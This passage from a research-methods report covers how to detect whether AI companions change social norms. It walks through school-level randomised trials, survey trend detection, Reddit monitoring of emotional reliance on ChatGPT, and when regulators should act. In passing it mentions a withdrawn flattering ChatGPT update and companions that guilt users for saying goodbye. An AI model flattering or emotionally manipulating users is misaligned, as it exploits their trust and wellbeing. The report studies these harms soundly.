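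Two-stage randomisation does. Researchers first randomly choose which schools get a companion, and then randomly choose which students within those schools can use it. Suppose that at the end of the year, students' agreement that a good friend should reply the same evening looks like this:

| | Students with access | Students without access |
|---|---|---|
| Schools where half the students get access | 46% | 44% |
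| Schools where nobody gets access | – | 40% |

The spillover is 44 − 40 = 4 points, and the total effect on students with access is 46 − 40 = 6 points. A trial run only in the schools in the first row would have measured 46 − 44 = 2 points and missed two thirds of the total effect.

Researchers can also vary the share of students who get access, for example 25% in some schools and 75% in others. If spillover is proportional to use, it should be three times as large in the second group. If the norm has a tipping point, there might be almost no change at 25% and a large change at 75%. Each extra share needs its own set of schools, which makes the study much more expensive.

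A cheaper option is to study the friends and partners of users. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who want to try a companion, ask each to name two close friends who don't use one, and then give a random half of the recruits access. With 1,000 friends in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.13. That difference is large for an effect that has to pass through another person, and the design can't detect changes that spread through the media or institutions.

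Without an experiment, researchers can compare non-users in areas where many people use companions with non-users in areas where few do. Like studies of Facebook's arrival at colleges, this comparison captures the exposure of a whole community. But people who still don't use companions in a high-use area are likely to be unusual.

A better comparison selects people by traits they had before companions spread. Researchers could use a 2026 survey to estimate how likely each person was to become a user, then compare the least likely people in one area with the least likely in the other, whether or not they later started using companions. If no such survey exists, people over 75 might be a rough substitute. The areas may still differ in other ways, so researchers would also need to check for parallel trends.

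### A study in 120 schools

Suppose 120 secondary schools already plan to introduce a chatbot for emotional support. Researchers then don't have to persuade schools to adopt something they don't want, although students and parents would still have to consent. A computer randomly picks 60 schools to start this year, and the other 60 start next year. Each school has 150 students aged 16 and 17, and in each of the first 60 schools, a random 75 get access. The researchers survey all students at the start and end of the school year about what they expect of friends and what they think most students expect.

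To measure spillover, they compare the students without access in the first 60 schools with a random half of the students in the schools that are waiting. If 60 of those 75 students answer both surveys, the number of schools needed depends on three things:

- **The smallest effect worth detecting.** For an 80% chance of finding d = 0.10, a study needs 1,570 unrelated students in each group.
- **How similar students in the same school are.** If their answers correlate at 0.02, the researchers have to multiply that number by 1 + 59 × 0.02 = 2.18, which gives about 3,420 students.
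- **How many answer in each school.** With 60 per school, 3,420 students means about 57 schools per group. Recruiting 60 allows for a few to drop out.

If answers within schools correlated at 0.05 instead, the study would need about 103 schools per group. At a correlation of 0.02, it would need more than 31 schools per group even with unlimited students.

The cost might look like this, with rough assumptions for the prices:

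| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schools' time and coordination | 120 schools × $3,000 | $360,000 |
| Surveys | 14,400 students × 2 surveys × $10 | $288,000 |
| Chatbot access | 4,500 students × 9 months × $5 | $202,500 |
| Research staff | 3 people × 2 years × $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Counsellors on call and independent monitoring | Fixed sum | $100,000 |
| Total | | $1,550,500 |

Even this study could detect only a strong spillover. Because many students already use other chatbots, access might raise regular use by only 40 percentage points among those who get it, and by 20 points across the whole year group. If spillover is proportional to use, shifting the other students by d = 0.10 would then require an effect of d = 0.5 if everyone used a companion. That is two and a half times the affirming chatbot's effect on its own users' satisfaction in the three-week trial. Detecting a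 spillover half as large would take four times as many schools.

Students without access may also resent being left out, which could affect how they answer questions about friendship. That reaction would disappear if everyone had access, so the researchers should ask about it separately.

### Where these designs fail

A trial with very few groups can't rule out chance, however large the effect. Suppose researchers randomly choose three of six schools to receive an AI companion. There are only 20 ways to choose the three, so the most extreme possible result would come up by chance in one assignment out of 20, and an equally extreme result in the opposite direction in another. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. Standard formulas may still give a significant result, because they tend to underestimate the margin of error when there are few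 groups.

Online friendships also cross the boundaries between groups. Participants in Bursztyn and colleagues' study estimated that about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students, so about 40% were not. If companions affect people through their friends, a student in a school without the chatbot may be affected by friends in a school with it, which would make the estimated spillover too small. Choosing schools in towns far apart helps, as does asking students where their friends go to school. Neither helps if the change comes from a national messaging app or television, because the change would reach both groups of schools.

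Public text is no longer a reliable record of how people treat one another because AI writes so much of it. Common Crawl data suggest that AI writes a narrow majority of new articles on the web, according to Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that the share of scientific papers from one large publisher containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that such counts mix text drafted by AI with text by people whose own vocabulary has changed.

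A researcher who found that forum posts had become more polite since 2022 would not know whether people had become more polite or were letting ChatGPT write their posts. The trend might also reverse when a company updates its model. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found in 2.5 million papers that use of the words AI favours rises and falls as new models appear.

Online surveys can have the same problem if respondents paste in answers from a chatbot. In-person interviews, recordings of unscripted conversation and supervised student questionnaires are more expensive but harder to contaminate. Researchers who still want to use messages or posts should ask the people who wrote them whether AI helped. The answers would also be useful because a non-user who receives AI-drafted messages every day is exposed to AI too.

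## Deciding when a slow change is real and when to act

Surveying users and non-users with the same question every year can detect a change that has reached everybody, but it takes several years and can't show by itself what caused the change.

### How soon a yearly survey can show a drift

Suppose a survey asks 5,000 adults each year whether romance with an AI is acceptable. In the first year 17% say yes, the share CIP found in 2025, and the true figure then rises by 1 percentage point a year.

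1. **Effective sample.** Weighting a survey to match the population makes its results less precise. A design effect of 1.5 means that 5,000 answers are worth 5,000 / 1.5 = 3,333 from a simple random sample.
2. **Error in one survey.** The standard error of the first result is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 3,333) = 0.0065, or 0.65 points.
3. **Error in the trend.** Researchers fit a straight line through the yearly results. The standard error of its slope is roughly the error of one survey divided by √(T(T² − 1)/12), where T is the number of surveys. For four surveys that is about 0.30 points a year.
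4. **Comparison.** For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true slope must be at least 2.8 times its standard error. Here it is 1 / 0.30 = 3.3 times, so four surveys are enough.

| Surveys so far | Years since the first | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 points | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.47 points | 57% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.30 points | 91% |

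Larger or more frequent surveys shorten the wait, but not by much.

| Design | Years until the chance reaches 80% | Interviews by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people a year | 6 | 7,000 |
| 5,000 people a year | 3 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 people every six months | 2.5 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 people a year | 2 | 30,000 |
| 5,000 people every three months | 2 | 45,000 |

Surveying more people each time is a cheaper way to detect a steady trend early than running extra surveys, because the earliest and latest surveys contribute most to the estimate. Frequent surveys are still useful for showing whether a change was gradual or sudden, which matters if norms have tipping points.

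Slower drifts take longer to detect. With a sample of 5,000 people a year, a rise of 0.5 points a year takes five years to detect, and a rise of 0.2 points a year takes ten. By then, almost everyone might be using AI companions.

These figures account only for sampling error. Survey results also shift from year to year because of a popular film, a scandal or a new survey company. If these typically push the result up or down by 0.7 points, the 1-point rise takes four years to detect instead of three. Detecting it would still take three years if the survey interviewed the entire population, because a bigger sample does not reduce this kind of error.

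### Separating AI from other trends

A rise in acceptance could come from three sources. People's views may change as they get older (an age effect), everyone's views may change at about the same time (a period effect), or each generation may grow up with different views and keep them (a cohort effect). Bell (2020) explains in *Age period cohort analysis* that no statistical method can fully separate the three, because any two of age, current year and year of birth determine the third.

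An invented example shows the problem. These are the shares who accept romance with an AI:

| Age | 2027 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 40% |
| 35 | 25% | 35% |
| 45 | 20% | 30% |

At least three explanations fit this table exactly:

| Explanation | Effect of being ten years older | Change affecting everyone over ten years | Effect of being born ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone changed | −5 | +10 | 0 |
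| Only the generations differ | +5 | 0 | +10 |
| A mixture | 0 | +5 | +5 |

If everyone changed, something between 2027 and 2037 caused it, and that might be AI companions. If only the generations differ, the cause may date from people's childhoods, before companions existed. Surveying more people wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same answers.

Researchers can still narrow the possibilities by making an assumption, as long as they state it. If they are confident that getting older doesn't by itself make people more accepting of AI romance, they can rule out the second explanation, and the change affecting everyone must be at least 5 points. Bell warns that methods that seem to need no assumption have a hidden one. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a case in which Keyes used such a method to explain the rise in autism diagnoses,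 and Spiers pointed out that it could as easily have given the opposite conclusion.

The problem affects only straight-line trends. Researchers can identify sudden jumps and bends, so a useful test is whether a trend became steeper when companions spread. Some relevant trends began much earlier. The number of words people spoke each day was already falling between 2005 and 2019, so a further fall would be evidence of an AI effect only if it were faster. Even a bend around 2023 would be ambiguous, because social life was also recovering from the pandemic.

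Comparison questions, such as the one about returning borrowed money, help account for causes that affect many attitudes at once, but using them delays detection. Suppose the expectation of quick replies rises by 1 percentage point a year and the answer to the comparison question by 0.6, a difference of 0.4 points a year. If both start at 17% and people's answers to the two questions are unrelated, it would take eight years of surveying 5,000 people to detect the difference, but only three to detect the rise in the expectation of quick replies. A positive correlation between the answers would reduce the eight years needed.

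### False alarms

Testing for a trend after every survey raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing is changing and researchers run a test at the 5% level each year for ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 25%. Testing more questions also raises the risk. With 20 unrelated questions, the chance is 64% in a single year.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. For 20 questions and ten yearly tests, each test would use a significance level of 0.025%, so a slope would have to be about 3.7 times its standard error instead of 2. This stricter threshold delays detection of the 1-point rise by only one survey, from the fourth to the fifth, because evidence of a steady trend builds up quickly.

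When data arrive every day, researchers can use a test that lets them check the results as often as they like. In one version, they start with an imaginary $1, bet each day that a topic is more common than its baseline, and raise an alarm if the $1 grows to $10. If the topic is no more common than its baseline, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so the chance of ever reaching $10 and raising a false alarm is at most 10%. To monitor 64 topics with the same overall risk, they would start with $1 for each topic and raise an alarm only when one reached $640.

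Neither method works if researchers choose the question or threshold after seeing the data. So before the first survey, they should publish an analysis plan that states the question, the threshold, and what they will do if the result crosses it.

### A faster signal from Reddit

Public posts are much cheaper to collect than surveys, and new ones appear every day. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people in Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, found recurring themes in the text, and a language model then labelled which posts contained each theme.

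Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Only 364 posts were about both, so the two seem largely separate.

Both trends became steeper around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the researchers' model allowed a trend to change slope only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases, so it could not have picked a date between them, such as the arrival of ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024. Dai and colleagues note this and do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

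They then replayed the data in order, using the betting method, to see when monitoring would have detected themes that had become at least 5% more common than before. A theme described as emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant would have set off an alarm on 20 October 2024 if it had been the only theme monitored, and on 17 December if it had been one of 64.

These dates benefit from hindsight, because the researchers chose the theme knowing that emotional reliance would matter. The result also depends on having a good description of the theme. When they used themes learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, no alarm went off. With themes learned by September 2023, the closest match was medical and psychological advice, and the alarm came between late November 2024 and the end of May 2025, depending on the settings.

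The method could have provided numbers months before anyone else published them, but people already suspected the problem by then. Dai and colleagues say the signal came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the impact. It did precede OpenAI's publication of a trial on emotional use in March 2025, the withdrawal of a flattering update in April and the first press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT in May. But their own timeline shows that OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance as a possible risk in August 2024, and the *Washington Post* covered therapy with chatbots on 25 October, five days after the earliest alarm.

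Posts also measure what people find worth posting about, which can differ greatly from what they do. The share of posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, probably because using ChatGPT to write code had become ordinary or because programmers had moved to other forums. Posts about AI partners might likewise become rarer as having one becomes normal. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and educated.

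Counting posts in companion forums is no more reliable. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight such forums. Only 45% were about the user's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships.

Reddit is therefore most useful for deciding what to ask in a proper survey. An alarm in late 2024 could have prompted researchers to add a question about emotional reliance to the next year's surveys, but it could not have shown whether anyone's expectations of friends had changed.

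### Watch, investigate, act

Researchers and regulators need to agree on how much evidence justifies which response. A simple rule could have three levels:

| Level | Evidence required | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One early sign, such as an alarm from public posts, a gap between heavy and light users, or a drift on one survey question | Add the question to large surveys that include non-users, and record a baseline |
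| Investigate | A drift that crosses the published threshold and is larger than on comparison questions, or a randomised trial that changed an expectation | Start a panel and longer experiments, and ask companies for release dates and holdouts |
| Act | Two designs with different weaknesses agree. At least one has a credible comparison group, at least one covers non-users, and the change is harmful and larger than the minimum set in advance | Change the feature responsible in a way that can be undone, and keep measuring |

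The most important part of the rule is that the designs must have different weaknesses. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement between methods is convincing when they depend on different assumptions. A three-week trial can't show long-term effects, and a comparison of states with different laws may reflect other differences between the states, but these two problems are unlikely to produce the same false result. Two surveys comparing heavy and light users would count as one design, because loneliness could bias both.

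A concern should not move down the list just because a short trial found no effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook users in the United States saw a message showing which of their friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of individuals alone would have missed most of the effect. Better reasons to move a concern down are that the drift stops, that it appears equally in comparison questions, or that a long trial of whole groups rules out any effect large enough to matter.

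Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a public list that would work in a similar way. People would report problems, and possible harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. A listing would mean only that the problem would be bad if it were real.

By this rule, the effort people expect from their friends is already at the investigate level, because a single conversation with an affirming chatbot raised it in the randomised experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. It is well short of the act level, since nobody has shown that the increase lasts or has spread to non-users. The same rule can also apply to benefits, with wider access as the response.

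### Signs of entrenchment

The clearest sign that a norm is entrenched is that it outlasts its cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this asymmetry hysteresis. In an experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed their political opinions, but people who switched the other way did not.

Studies in which people stop using companions are easy to misread. If people give up companions for a month and their expectations of friends stay the same, companions may never have affected those expectations, or may have changed them permanently. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-standing users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. Their fluency wouldn't drop, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers also need evidence of what happened when people first got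 access to companions. That evidence is becoming harder to collect as fewer people remain who have never used one.

The withdrawal also has to affect a whole group, for the same reason that comparing whole colleges helped in the study of Facebook. If a whole school lost access and its students still expected instant replies a year later, that would be much better evidence of entrenchment.

Change among non-users suggests that people have begun to pass the norm on to one another, so it may no longer depend on the technology. But non-users may just be adjusting to the users around them, and could change back.

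A change that is strongest among the youngest people may last longest. Suppose 40% of people who grew up with companions accept AI romance, compared with 20% of older people, and nobody ever changes their mind. If younger people replace 1.5% of the adult population each year, overall acceptance will rise by 0.3 percentage points a year for decades, even if companions disappear. But young people may grow out of their views, and if the gap closes as they reach their thirties, it was an effect of age.

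### The dispute over acting early

Many past warnings about new media now look exaggerated. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films (Orben, 2020, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*). In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for youth crime and helped bring about laws restricting them, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

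Orben thinks panics about new technologies follow a cycle. The public becomes worried, politicians ask scientists for an answer, and the scientists start again from basic questions because they have no shared theory to build on. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

Grady and Castro (2023) apply the idea of a tech panic to generative AI in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They urge policymakers to pause new laws aimed at the technology until the "hysteria" has passed.

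The history of worries about new technology is a good reason to demand strong evidence before restricting anything, but weak evidence that companions are harmless. According to Orben, earlier worries faded because people found something new to worry about, not because research had settled the question. Even if radio had permanently changed family life, people would have stopped worrying once the change seemed normal.

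Because of Collingridge's dilemma, Orben suggests making policy decisions early, perhaps with the help of a "science court" of experts, and then monitoring and correcting them. But she rejects the precautionary principle, under which a company must prove that its product is harmless, because it neglects benefits and could hold back useful technology.

Five years later, Orben argued more forcefully for speed in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), written with J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University. The paper begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose death a London coroner linked partly to online content while scientists were still debating whether such content causes harm. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias argue that companies spend too little on safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists can't produce good evidence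 in time, and the companies then cite the lack of evidence to resist regulation.

Their remedy is "minimum viable evidence", a threshold for beginning to test solutions. Panels of experts or affected people would set the threshold, and tests would run alongside research into the harm. The threshold would be lower for companies that obstruct research, giving them a reason to cooperate. Under the three-level rule, such tests could begin at the investigate level.

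The strongest argument against acting early is that companions may be helping people who have few alternatives. Linthicum lists possible benefits including less loneliness, a safe place to practise social skills, and support for people with no other source of it, and treats the net effect as an open question. Participants at the Stanford workshop behind that report disagreed about where protecting adults becomes paternalism. In the Reddit data, about 20% of posts about therapy also described ChatGPT having a positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People who had a good experience may be more likely to post, but their accounts are still some evidence of benefit.

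How sure regulators need to be depends on what they plan to do. If F is the damage from acting needlessly and M is the damage from wrongly failing to act, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the harm is real exceeds F / (F + M). Suppose regulators are considering whether to stop companions from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Few people would miss this behavior, so M might be four times F, and a probability above 20% would be enough. Banning companions would take away some people's main source of support, so F might be four times M, and regulators would need to be more than 80% sure.

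How bad each outcome would be is a value judgement, and an entrenched norm would make M larger because the harm would last longer. But the calculation shows why the same evidence can justify changing a feature without justifying a ban. If companies introduced the change to randomly chosen groups first, regulators would also learn whether it worked.
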